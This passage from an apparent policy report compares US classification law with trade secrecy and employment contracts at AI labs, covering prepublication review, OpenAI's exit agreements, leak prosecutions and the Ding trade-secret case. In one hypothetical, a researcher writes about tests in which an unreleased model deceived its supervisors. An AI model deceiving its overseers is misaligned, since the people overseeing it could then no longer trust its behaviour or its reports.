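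American control had less effect abroad. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia in the late 1950s. In 1960 the United States tightened secrecy over the technology and persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their work. Zippe returned to Europe and continued his work there. Centrifuges based on the design became the foundation of a European enrichment industry.

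SILEX, the laser process that the Department of Energy classified in 2001, also came from abroad. Silex Systems, a private Australian company, had developed it and found an American partner, the enrichment company USEC, to help pay for the work. The Australian and American governments had signed a cooperation agreement before the department classified SILEX, and Australia classified the technology too. Silex Systems kept its commercial rights and later licensed the process to General Electric.

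The company thus gave up control over disclosure but kept ownership, and in return it could develop the process in the world's largest nuclear market. SILEX is therefore poor evidence of how the government would fare against a company that refused to cooperate, but it does show that a technology can be both a private firm's commercial property and a state secret.

### Why AI labs can avoid secrecy orders

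The Invention Secrecy Act applies only when somebody seeks a patent. Suppose an AI lab discovers a training method that halves the computing power a model needs. If the lab applies for a patent, an examiner may refer the application to a defense agency, which could bar the lab from describing the method to anyone without permission. If the lab instead keeps the method as a trade secret, no examiner sees it, so no agency can issue an order. The lab can use the method and license it to other firms, subject to export controls and other laws.

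A lab that publishes immediately also avoids secrecy orders, and it can still seek a patent, because US patent law generally gives inventors a year to apply after they disclose an invention themselves. Nestor argues that patent reforms that took effect in 2013 widened the exceptions for prior disclosure and made secrecy orders less effective. The Act works best against an inventor who plans to publish but files for a patent first, and it has little effect on the most secretive or most open labs.

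Some AI developers do seek patents, and Google holds one on the transformer, the design behind most large language models. But a patent on a training method is hard to enforce, because a competitor can use the method inside its own data centers without outsiders noticing. Competitors could also learn the method from the patent application. A lab doesn't need a patent to protect model weights, since it can sell access to a model without handing them over.

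If agencies issued many secrecy orders on AI inventions, labs would have another reason not to apply for patents, and the government would learn less about AI research than it does now. Gross notes that firms may avoid patents to escape secrecy orders, and officials who discussed a peacetime program in 1945 feared that it would lead inventors to hide their work. Industry groups raised a similar objection in 2012, when the Patent Office asked whether it should extend secrecy orders to economically important inventions.

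There is no public evidence of a secrecy order on a frontier lab's model or training method. This absence is weak evidence that none exists, because the Patent Office's figures break down orders by agency and type but not by technology. Orders on military uses of AI are more plausible, since the Navy and Air Force sponsored 281 of the 356 new orders in fiscal 2024 and both buy AI systems from contractors.

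## What people with access must sign, and how long it binds them

Agencies and companies usually ask people to sign a secrecy agreement before giving them access to secrets. A person with a security clearance promises secrecy for life, and may also have to submit their writing to the government before anyone else reads it. An employee of a technology company signs a private contract, whose force depends on its wording and on state law. The government can bind an inventor without a signed agreement by issuing a secrecy order.

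### The forms a cleared person signs

Everyone who gains access to classified information signs Standard Form 312, the Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement. In *Edgar v. Haines*, the federal appeals judge Niemeyer (2021) explains that signers promise never to reveal classified information unless they have verified that the recipient may receive it or have written permission. The promise applies during the job and "at all times thereafter." An engineer who retired in 1990 must still keep a secret from that time if the government has not declassified it.

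People who handle Sensitive Compartmented Information (intelligence kept under extra access controls to protect sources and methods) also sign Form 4414. It requires them to submit any related writing, including fiction, to the agency that gave them access. Form 312 imposes no such general duty, but an agency's own rules may. The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, also have their own secrecy agreements, with no end date.

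### How prepublication review works

The duty to submit writings before publishing them, known as prepublication review, covers more than books. The CIA's *Prepublication Classification Review Board*, a page of guidance for authors, lists résumés, blogs, speeches, screenplays and even tattoos. A former officer can write about gardening or wine without approval, but must get approval for a spy novel before showing it to an editor, a co-author or a relative. Under a similar Justice Department rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), an author who fails to submit a covered text breaches the agreement even if the text contains no secrets.

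Each agency decides what it wants to see and how quickly it aims to answer. Niemeyer describes four agencies' rules, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's *PrePublication Review* gives estimates for that agency.

| Agency | What authors must submit | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Material that mentions the CIA, or intelligence on subjects where the author had classified access | 30 days as a general rule, longer for long or complex works |
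| Defense Department | Official information on military matters, national security or other subjects of significant concern to the department | Authors should submit articles at least 10 working days before publication and books at least 30 |
| National Security Agency | Material that the author cannot be sure is unclassified and approved for release | 25 days |
| ODNI | Anything that discusses the office, the intelligence agencies or national security | 30 days |
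| DIA | Covered by the Defense Department's rules | Up to 15 business days for articles, about 30 to 90 for books |

These are targets, and the CIA warns authors that even a résumé may take several weeks or months. A manuscript often takes longer when it concerns several agencies, because the first one sends it to the others.

Reviewers may remove much less than they may read. The CIA's *Prepublication Review Information* (2018) told former staff that its review board would check their work only for classified information. The Defense Department can also remove export-controlled information and unclassified details that together would expose a secret. Authors can appeal within the agency and then go to court.

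### Marchetti, Snepp and Edgar

Victor Marchetti left the CIA in 1969 after 14 years and began to write about it. In 1972 the government learned that a magazine article he had written was circulating among publishers, and asked a court to enforce his secrecy agreement. In *United States v. Marchetti* (Haynsworth, 1972), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia and Maryland, upheld the agreement but set limits. The CIA could withhold approval only for classified information that was not already public, and had to answer within 30 days. Marchetti could ask a judge to review a refusal. The judge would consider whether the information was classified and whether it had become public, but not whether it deserved to be secret. Judge Craven, also on the panel, objected to that last restriction and would have let authors prove that a classification was arbitrary.

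The ruling still gave Marchetti some bargaining power. The government first demanded 339 deletions from the resulting book, but cut the number to 168 after negotiating with his lawyers, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*.

Frank Snepp, another former CIA officer, published a book about the agency's work in South Vietnam without submitting it for review. The government did not contend that the book contained secrets. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless awarded the government all of Snepp's profits in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). It did so through a constructive trust, which treats money gained by a breach of trust as the property of the person wronged. Snepp had already received about $60,000 in advances.

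The majority reasoned that Snepp did wrong by skipping the review, whatever the book contained, because an officer who relies on personal judgment might reveal something that the CIA, with its wider knowledge, would have recognized as harmful. The agency's director had testified that some foreign sources had stopped working with it because of Snepp's book and others like it. The majority also thought that taking the profits would deter authors better than a trial over damages, in which the CIA might have to reveal more secrets to prove its case. Justice Stevens and two colleagues dissented, arguing that no statute authorized this remedy and that Snepp had not harmed the interest in confidentiality that the contract protected.

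The two decisions are hard to reconcile on who must go to court. Haynsworth said the author must, while the Supreme Court wrote in a footnote that the CIA would have had to seek an injunction if it and Snepp could not agree. An author who submits a manuscript and then publishes over the agency's objections therefore takes a serious legal risk.

In 2019, five former employees challenged the prepublication review systems at the CIA, the Defense Department, the NSA and ODNI. The Fourth Circuit ruled against them in 2021. Judge Niemeyer compared review to a funnel, in which agencies take in a wide range of writing to remove a narrow range of secrets. The plaintiffs had complained that agencies cut facts already in the press, but Niemeyer answered that a former official who repeats a leaked fact can confirm it in a way that an outside reporter cannot. The court did not decide whether particular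 reviews had taken too long, because the plaintiffs had challenged the rules themselves and a few slow reviews could not make those rules unconstitutional. The plaintiffs petitioned the Supreme Court that November, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Edgar v. Haines (formerly Edgar v. Ratcliffe)*, but it declined to hear the case.

### Volume, delay and favoritism

Review benefits authors. The CIA calls it a "safe harbor" from legal liability, since an author who publishes a cleared text need not guess which details are still secret. But the CIA now reviews far more writing than it did in Snepp's time. It reviewed 42 works in 1977, 148 in 1980 and more than 1,800 manuscripts in 2010, according to Rebecca H. (2016), in *The “Right to Write” in the Information Age*, an article in the CIA's own journal. The FBI's count rose from 69 in 2000 to 223 in 2013. By 2019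 the CIA was receiving an average of more than 3,000 manuscripts a year, according to ClearanceJobs, a news site for cleared workers. ClearanceJobs also cited a 2015 CIA overview in which the average reviewer examined more than 736 pages a day, which works out to about 39 seconds a page over an eight-hour day.

The delays in the *Edgar* case are consistent with that pace. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst, waited 11 months for a decision on a book called *Whistleblower at the CIA*, although the agency had usually cleared earlier manuscripts in under two. Richard Immerman, a historian who had worked at ODNI, submitted a history of the CIA and got it back about six months later with heavy cuts. *Edgar v. Haines*, an account by the ACLU, which represented the writers, reports that all the cuts concerned publicly sourced material, some of it published by the CIA itself. Immerman appealed and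 eventually printed about 80 percent of what the agencies had removed. Timothy Edgar, also formerly of ODNI, accepted cuts to avoid delaying a book and to stay on good terms with the reviewers.

Marchetti and Immerman both recovered much of their text, which suggests that reviewers cut too much on the first reading. Authors who appeal probably have better grounds than most, so the error rate for all manuscripts may be lower. Rebecca H. attributes some of these errors to the CIA board's lack of a complete, searchable archive of what it had already cleared. Several authors found that the board blacked out passages it had once approved. The agency's inspector general criticized the board's record-keeping in 1981 and again in 2009.

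Rebecca H. also reports complaints of favoritism. One former CIA director published before the board had finished its review and suffered no apparent penalty. The board allowed very little when Porter Goss led the agency and much more under George Tenet, Michael Hayden and Leon Panetta. Bailey, writing in the *National Security Law Journal*, proposed that the Director of National Intelligence publish one clear standard and require every agency to offer an appeal.

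Review can also fail to keep a text secret. In 2010 a former DIA officer published a war memoir that the Defense Department had not reviewed, and the department tried to buy up the copies. Some had already reached the public, according to Federal News Network. The author then issued a redacted edition, so anyone who owned both versions could see what the department wanted to hide.

### What a technology employee signs

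A technology company usually has no right to read a former employee's manuscript. It relies on several contract terms that start when the employee joins or leaves:

- An NDA covers confidential information, for a fixed number of years or for as long as the information stays confidential.
- An invention assignment gives the company ownership of what the employee invents. California exempts inventions that employees make on their own time without company equipment or secrets, unless the invention relates to the company's business or results from work done for it. For an AI researcher, that exception covers most ideas about AI.
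- A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even if the criticism is true and reveals nothing confidential.
- A non-compete clause forbids the employee to work for a rival for some period after leaving.

The dissenters in *Snepp* compared prepublication review to a non-compete clause, which courts enforce only within reasonable limits. The majority replied that law meant to preserve competition had no bearing on a CIA contract. That law does apply to private employers, and it is especially strict in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. An 1872 California statute makes nearly all employee non-competes void, and since 2024 it has applied even to contracts signed in another state.

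A researcher can leave one San Francisco lab on Friday and start at its competitor on Monday. The old employer can sue if the researcher takes files or reveals a specific secret. But California courts, unlike those in some other states, won't bar a person from a job on the theory that they would inevitably use what they know. Researchers who change jobs therefore spread general know-how between California labs without stealing documents.

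British courts will enforce a non-compete if it is reasonable. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind had held some of its London staff to non-competes of up to a year while continuing to pay them. AI research moves fast, so a year-long non-compete can protect a training method until it is out of date.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise not to criticize the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging the agreement would violate it. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the promise, could lose all the company equity they had already earned, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars (quoted in Willison 2024).

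Companies often pay severance in return for such a promise. OpenAI instead made employees sign to keep compensation they already had. Its termination letter gave them 60 days to sign a release of legal claims, and some had only a week to decide, according to Gizmodo.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reprints the statement, in which Altman also denied having known about the provision and called the episode embarrassing. Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reports the same denial. Vox then obtained company documents that contained equity provisions and reportedly bore Altman's signature. Altman may have signed them without reading them closely. But the threat of losing equity could deter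 employees from speaking even if OpenAI never carried it out, because they had only the contract to go by.

Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. It also removed those terms from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from them. These changes let people criticize OpenAI but not reveal its confidential information. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms. It said it was removing them and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

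The labs have disclosed little about the contracts they have used since. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026 and publicly warned of risks. Former staff can evidently voice general alarm, but whether they could describe a particular test result depends on NDAs that outsiders have not seen.

### Two memoirs about a safety problem

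Suppose a physicist leaves a nuclear weapons laboratory and writes a memoir about a flaw that could make a warhead explode by accident. The physicist signed Form 312, and also signed Form 4414 for work on foreign weapons, which the book describes too. The physicist must submit the manuscript to the government before showing it to an agent or publisher. Reviewers can probably cut the flaw because it is weapon design information, which is Restricted Data, but they may not cut it merely because it is embarrassing. If the physicist publishes anyway, the government can ask a judge for an injunction. If the physicist never submitted the book, the government can claim the profits without showing that it contained a secret. The physicist could also lose their clearance, and with it most jobs in the field, and could go to prison for revealing Restricted Data.

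The government does not always use these powers. Kenneth Ford, who had worked on the first hydrogen bomb, wrote a memoir from which the Department of Energy wanted to cut, by his estimate, a tenth. He rejected most of the cuts and published the book in 2015. The department took no known legal action.

Suppose an AI researcher leaves a San Francisco lab and writes about tests in which an unreleased model deceived its supervisors. Unless the contract provides for review, the researcher can send the manuscript straight to a publisher. The researcher can safely make general criticisms if no non-disparagement clause applies, but the NDA probably covers the test results. The lab could sue or, if the contract provides for it, take the dispute to a private arbitrator. Like the physicist, the researcher could report the problem to certain officials under legal protections that do not cover a book.

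The lab would find it harder to stop the publisher, which signed nothing. In March 2025 an arbitrator ordered Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, to stop promoting her memoir criticizing the company because her severance agreement had a non-disparagement clause. Her publisher kept selling the book, and it became a bestseller.

The researcher risks damages, legal costs and any equity the contract lets the lab take back. The lab might also claim the book's profits, since Justice Stevens accepted in *Snepp* that an employer may recover what an employee earns by exploiting confidential information. But the lab would have to identify confidential information in the book, which the government did not have to do in Snepp's case.

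## How breaches are punished

Taking an author's profits is a civil penalty. The government can also prosecute a person who reveals classified information, and it alone decides whether to bring the case. A company can sue over stolen trade secrets without anyone's permission, but only prosecutors can seek a prison sentence.

### The Espionage Act and the Atomic Energy Act

Congress passed the Espionage Act in 1917, before the modern classification system existed, so its main sections protect "information relating to the national defense" whether or not an official has classified it. The Atomic Energy Act gives nuclear secrets additional protection.

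| Law | Conduct | Required state of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage Act, 18 U.S.C. 793 | Giving defense information to someone not entitled to it, or keeping it without authority | Willfulness; for information that is not in a document, also reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign nation | 10 years |
| Espionage Act, 18 U.S.C. 794 | Passing defense information to a foreign government | Intent or reason to believe that it will be used to harm the United States or help a foreign nation | Life, or death in some cases |
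| 18 U.S.C. 798 | Disclosing classified information about codes or intercepted communications | Knowledge and willfulness | 10 years |
| Atomic Energy Act, 42 U.S.C. 2274 | Communicating Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life |
| Same section | Same conduct | Reason to believe that the data will be used in that way | 10 years |
| Atomic Energy Act, 42 U.S.C. 2277 | Disclosure of Restricted Data by current or former officials and contractors | Knowledge | $12,500 fine, no prison |

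Under sections 793 and 794, prosecutors must convince a jury that the information concerned national defense and that the government kept it closely held. A Top Secret stamp is strong evidence but not conclusive. Section 793 also covers people who lose defense documents through gross negligence, but prosecutors rarely use that provision.

None of these laws excuses a disclosure because it served the public. A person acts willfully if they know their conduct is unlawful, whatever their motive. Judges therefore usually keep evidence of motive from the jury, though motive can still affect the sentence. When Daniel Ellsberg stood trial for copying the Pentagon Papers, the judge would not let him tell the jury why he had done it. The judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct.

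Britain punishes leaks more leniently, with a maximum of two years in prison under the Official Secrets Act 1989. Prosecutors must usually prove that an official's disclosure caused damage or was likely to, but current and former members of the intelligence services commit a crime if they reveal anything about their intelligence work without authority. In 2002 the House of Lords ruled against David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, and confirmed that the Act has no public-interest defense.

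Britain's National Security Act 2023 makes spying for a foreign state a separate crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, and punishes taking trade secrets for a foreign power with up to 14 years. But Britain has no general crime of trade secret theft, so a Google DeepMind researcher in London who took a training method to a British competitor would mainly face a civil suit.

### Sentences for leaks

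American judges have given leakers very different sentences. The table includes one recent espionage case for comparison. In that case, Jinchao Wei sold defense information to a Chinese intelligence officer for $12,000, according to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to 200 Months for Spying for China*.

| Person | Position | Year of sentence | Sentence |
|---|---|---:|---|
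| Samuel Morison | Navy intelligence analyst | 1985 | 2 years; pardoned in 2001 |
| Chelsea Manning | Army intelligence analyst | 2013 | 35 years; released in 2017 after President Obama shortened the sentence |
| Jeffrey Sterling | Former CIA officer | 2015 | 3 years 6 months |
| Reality Winner | NSA contractor | 2018 | 5 years 3 months |
| Daniel Hale | Former Air Force analyst and contractor | 2021 | 3 years 9 months |
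| Joshua Schulte | Former CIA software engineer | 2024 | 40 years, partly for possessing child sexual abuse images |
| Jack Teixeira | Air National Guard member | 2024 | 15 years |
| Asif Rahman | CIA analyst | 2025 | 3 years 1 month |
| Jinchao Wei (espionage) | Navy sailor | 2026 | 16 years 8 months |

The longest leak sentences went to people who released large collections of secrets. Those who disclosed a few documents or facts mostly received between two and five years. The table leaves out people who have not been sentenced, such as Edward Snowden, who was charged in 2013 after he had left the country.

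Federal sentencing guidelines help explain why even a small leak can lead to years in prison. They are advisory, but judges must calculate the recommended range before choosing a sentence. For someone with no criminal record who passes on Top Secret defense information, the starting range is 87 to 108 months, before reductions for a guilty plea and other adjustments. That range depends on the classification level, so prosecutors don't have to quantify the harm. For trade secret theft, the starting range is zero to six months and rises mainly with the owner's financial loss.

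### Civil claims for trade secrets

Most trade secret disputes never involve prosecutors. A company that sues under the Defend Trade Secrets Act must show that it owned a trade secret related to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, and that the defendant wrongfully acquired, disclosed or used it. It must prove this only by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that its account is more likely true than not. It generally has three years to sue from when it discovered the theft or should have discovered it.

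The company's most urgent need is usually an injunction, because publication can destroy the secret. A judge can order the defendant to return files and stop using them. The judge can also restrict a former employee's new work based on evidence that the person is likely to misuse a secret, but not merely because of what the person knows. In extraordinary circumstances, a court can have officers seize computers or documents before the defendant learns of the case.

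A company can recover its own losses and any further profit the defendant made from the secret. If neither is easy to measure, the court may instead award a reasonable royalty, the price a willing buyer would have paid to use the secret. If the theft was willful and malicious, the court can award up to twice the damages on top of the original amount and make the defendant pay the company's legal fees. Awards can be very large but may be overturned on appeal. In 2022 a Virginia jury awarded the software company Appian more than $2 billion against its competitor Pegasystems under the state's trade secret law. An appeals court overturned the award two years later and ordered a new trial.

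Companies often have reasons not to sue. They must identify the secret to the court and to the defendant's lawyers, though judges can seal the details. Suing also reveals to customers and investors that the company lost control of something valuable. The government faces a similar problem in leak trials, where it may have to use classified evidence.

### Suits between AI labs

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that Li had copied confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI for OpenAI while xAI tried to recover the files. California's ban on non-competes did not prevent this, because the order rested on evidence of copying and was meant to end once the files were gone.

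The following month xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI employees to obtain source code and other secrets. Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to file a new version. The complaint described what several former employees had taken, but it did not plausibly allege that OpenAI had told them to take it or had used it. A lab that hires a competitor's researcher is not automatically liable for files the researcher brings along, but it becomes liable if it acquires or uses the secrets and knows, or has reason to know, that the researcher took them improperly.

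It is difficult for a company to prove from outside that a competitor used its trade secrets. If OpenAI had used an xAI training method, the evidence would be in OpenAI's code and messages, which xAI could demand only if its complaint survived dismissal. A competitor's model might improve for many other reasons. Suits against individual employees are easier because the employer usually has records of what they downloaded.

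A lab can also take its evidence to prosecutors. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reported that in October 2026 prosecutors charged a former member of OpenAI's product team with hiding a recording device inside toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. A court kept the engineer in custody after prosecutors pointed to his "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia," according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. Prosecutors still had to prove these allegations.

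### The two crimes in the Economic Espionage Act

Section 1831 of the Economic Espionage Act covers economic espionage, which is stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, its agent or a foreign instrumentality. An instrumentality is an organization that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or directs. A state-owned chip company would probably qualify, but a private startup would not qualify just because it was in China.

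Section 1832, which covers theft of trade secrets, requires no foreign connection. Prosecutors must show that the defendant meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. Like section 1831, it also covers attempts, conspiracies and knowing possession of stolen secrets.

Each count of economic espionage carries a maximum of 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine. Ordinary trade secret theft carries a maximum of 10 years and $250,000, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Congress set the same maximum prison term for ordinary trade secret theft as for a leak under section 793.

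### United States v. Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer working on the data centers that train large AI models. In May 2022 he began copying text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop. He then saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. By the following spring he had transferred 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. Prosecutors argued that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets. The Justice Department's often-quoted figure of more than 2,000 pages probably refers to those 105.

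The documents described Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Around June 2022, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own, Zhisuan. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

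Google locked Ding out of its network in late 2023, after learning that he had presented his startup to investors in China. Prosecutors said that he had asked a former intern to swipe his badge at a Google office while he was away. In December, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

Prosecutors charged Ding with theft in March 2024 and added economic espionage in February 2025. He faced seven counts of each, one for every category of secret. Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no foreign government had arranged the theft. Chhabria refused, ruling that section 1831 does not require a government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. But he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if a different country had been involved, according to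 Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

At the trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect the files. More than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them, and the lawyers called Google's confidentiality labels incoherent. They also said that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. The jury deliberated for three hours and convicted him on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The verdict suggests that a file can still contain a trade secret when a large company shares it widely among its staff, though Google's case would have been easier if fewer people had had access.

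Judge Chhabria doubted the espionage verdict because of the order of events. Ding had finished uploading the files by spring 2023, but the evidence of his interest in working with Chinese state bodies came mainly from that autumn. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* quotes Chhabria as saying it was "very hard" to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors replied that the December downloads were part of the same crime. Chhabria questioned how moving already stolen files to another computer could be a new theft, and noted that prosecutors had not presented it to the jury as one.

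In late June Chhabria refused to order an acquittal or a new trial but postponed his decision on whether Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government. On August 20 he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and let the theft convictions stand. The timing alone might not have justified the acquittal, because section 1831 also covers possession of a stolen secret, and Ding still had the files that autumn. But Chhabria found that by then Ding had only "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government," as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

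The distinction between making money from a government and benefiting it is debatable. A government that buys a better supercomputer also benefits from it. Ding wrote in his application to a state-sponsored talent program that he would help China reach international levels of computing power, and the jury could have read that as a plan to benefit the state. Chhabria evidently read it as a sales pitch, and he described the theft itself as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

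Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. The sentence's length may help Ding, a Chinese citizen, in any deportation case, because immigration law treats many theft convictions more harshly when the sentence is at least a year.

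Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reported it as $25,000. The higher figure is more likely, since the sentencing guidelines recommend a fine of at least $4,000 at the offense levels that match the engineer's prison term, though a judge may impose less.

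Ding was appealing his conviction as of October 19, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. That day the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four Chinese entities connected with the investment firm MiraclePlus. The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant amounts of the five entities' shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). A 2023 law on significant thefts of American trade secrets let the government impose the sanctions without convincing a jury, two months after it had failed to prove in court that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state.

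### Gong, Williams and Levandowski

Chenguang Gong pleaded guilty to a single count of ordinary theft and received a sentence nearly four times as long as Ding's. In 2023 Gong worked for a few months at a research company near Los Angeles and copied more than 3,600 files to personal storage devices. Some contained blueprints for sensors that detect nuclear missile launches from space, and others contained blueprints for sensors that help military aircraft evade heat-seeking missiles. In November 2025 a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison and ordered him to pay a $100,000 fine and $77,408 in restitution.

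The company had developed this technology for the US government, but Gong's crime was theft from the company. Many files had markings such as "Proprietary," "Export Controlled" and "For Official Use Only," a label for sensitive but unclassified information. According to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*, the secrets were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and Gong had earlier applied to Chinese talent programs. The most likely reasons for the longer sentence are the files' military use and high value.

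In February 2026 a judge gave Peter Williams, a former executive at the defense contractor L3Harris, an even longer sentence of 87 months for trade secret theft. Williams had sold a Russian broker, Operation Zero, hacking tools meant for the US government and its allies. The State Department sanctioned Operation Zero in its first use of the 2023 law, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

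Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer in Google's self-driving car program, downloaded thousands of files before leaving in 2016 and soon joined Uber, another American company. Waymo, the company that grew out of the program, sued Uber and settled in 2018 for Uber shares worth about $245 million. The judge, William Alsup, referred the matter to prosecutors, and Levandowski eventually pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft.

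In August 2020 Alsup called Levandowski's offense "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", sentenced him to 18 months in prison, and ordered him to pay a $95,000 fine and $756,499 in restitution, according to the Justice Department. Alsup postponed the prison term because of the pandemic, and President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021 before it began. An arbitration panel had also ordered Levandowski to pay Google $179 million, and he had filed for bankruptcy.

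### Whether classification deters more

Maximum sentences suggest that classification deters people more than trade secret law does. A person who gives defense secrets to a foreign government can be sentenced to life in prison, while someone who steals trade secrets for the same government faces up to 15 years per count. For disclosures that do not involve a foreign state, the maximum is 10 years per count under both section 793 and section 1832, and Gong's sentence was longer than Hale's or Rahman's.

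A long sentence also deters few people who do not expect to be caught. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 research review that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the length of the punishment. Most of that research concerned ordinary crime, so it may apply less well to an intelligence analyst or an engineer with a career to lose.

By this measure, classification looks weaker than its penalties suggest. From 2005 to 2009, intelligence agencies reported 183 unauthorized disclosures to the Justice Department, according to FBI figures provided to the Senate. The FBI opened 26 investigations and identified 14 suspects, or about one for every 13 reports. Monitoring has improved since then. In 2017 investigators found Winner within weeks, partly because the NSA could see who had printed the document, and in 2023 they arrested Teixeira within about a week of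 the first major news report. But prosecutors did not charge Hale until 2019, almost five years after the FBI searched his home.

No comparable figure exists for trade secrets, since companies don't have to report thefts and may not notice them. Ding copied files for about a year, and Google locked him out only after learning of his presentation in China. A thief who quietly joined a competitor might never have attracted attention. Even when a company discovers a theft, it has to decide whether to involve the authorities, and prosecutors have to agree to take the case.

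An agency can also suspend an employee's clearance on suspicion, which puts the employee's career at risk without a trial. An AI researcher dismissed by one lab can still look for work at another, although a public accusation of theft would make that harder. Classification therefore probably deters cleared employees more than trade secrecy deters AI researchers, but much of the difference comes from monitoring and the threat to careers. To get a similar effect, an AI lab could record who opens its most valuable files and investigate unusual copying, neither of which requires Congress to lengthen prison sentences.

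How well punishment deters people also depends on their motives. An engineer who steals a design to start a company may give up the plan if a court can take the profits. Someone who leaks because they believe the public is in danger has no profits to lose and may accept prison.

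## How often secrets reach the public

One way to measure how well an organization keeps secrets is its leak rate, the number of known unauthorized disclosures to the public or press each year per person with access. Neither the government nor companies publish this rate. The Justice Department counts the suspected leaks that agencies report to it, but it has usually released the figures only in response to Freedom of Information Act requests. Companies have no general duty to count their leaks or to say how many employees can open confidential files. The government and companies also have a reason to stay silent, because confirming a leak shows that the material is real.

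### The leak rate for classified information

In 2019, the latest year with public figures for both leak reports and access, US agencies reported about 2.4 suspected leaks per 100,000 people with access to classified information, or one for every 41,500 people. They sent the Justice Department 71 reports of suspected leaks that year, according to The Intercept's *CIA Drove Spike in Media Leak Investigation Requests Under Trump* (2021). The number of people with access was 2,949,756 on October 1, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). The rate excludes another 1.3 million people who were eligible but had no current access.

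The number of people with access to classified information is uncertain. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency, found that 63 percent of the clearance statistics it examined were inaccurate or incomplete. ClearanceJobs reports newer Pentagon figures of about 5.5 million people eligible for access in early fiscal 2026 and 2.2 to 2.4 million with access in recent years. But these figures leave out the NSA and three other intelligence agencies, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). No count includes members of Congress, because they can read classified information without a clearance.

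The number of reported leaks depends heavily on how eager agencies are to report them. They reported 18 in 2015 and 120 in 2017, which would be 0.6 and 4.1 per 100,000 for a population of the 2019 size. The average was 39 a year under President Obama and 104 in President Trump's first two years, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019). Some of that increase came from old cases. In the previous decade, the CIA sent 93 percent of its reports in the same year it opened a file on the leak. In 2017, under a new director who had promised to pursue leakers, the share was 41 percent. David Laufman, who then supervised leak investigations at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that a higher proportion of the reports were too weak to justify an investigation.

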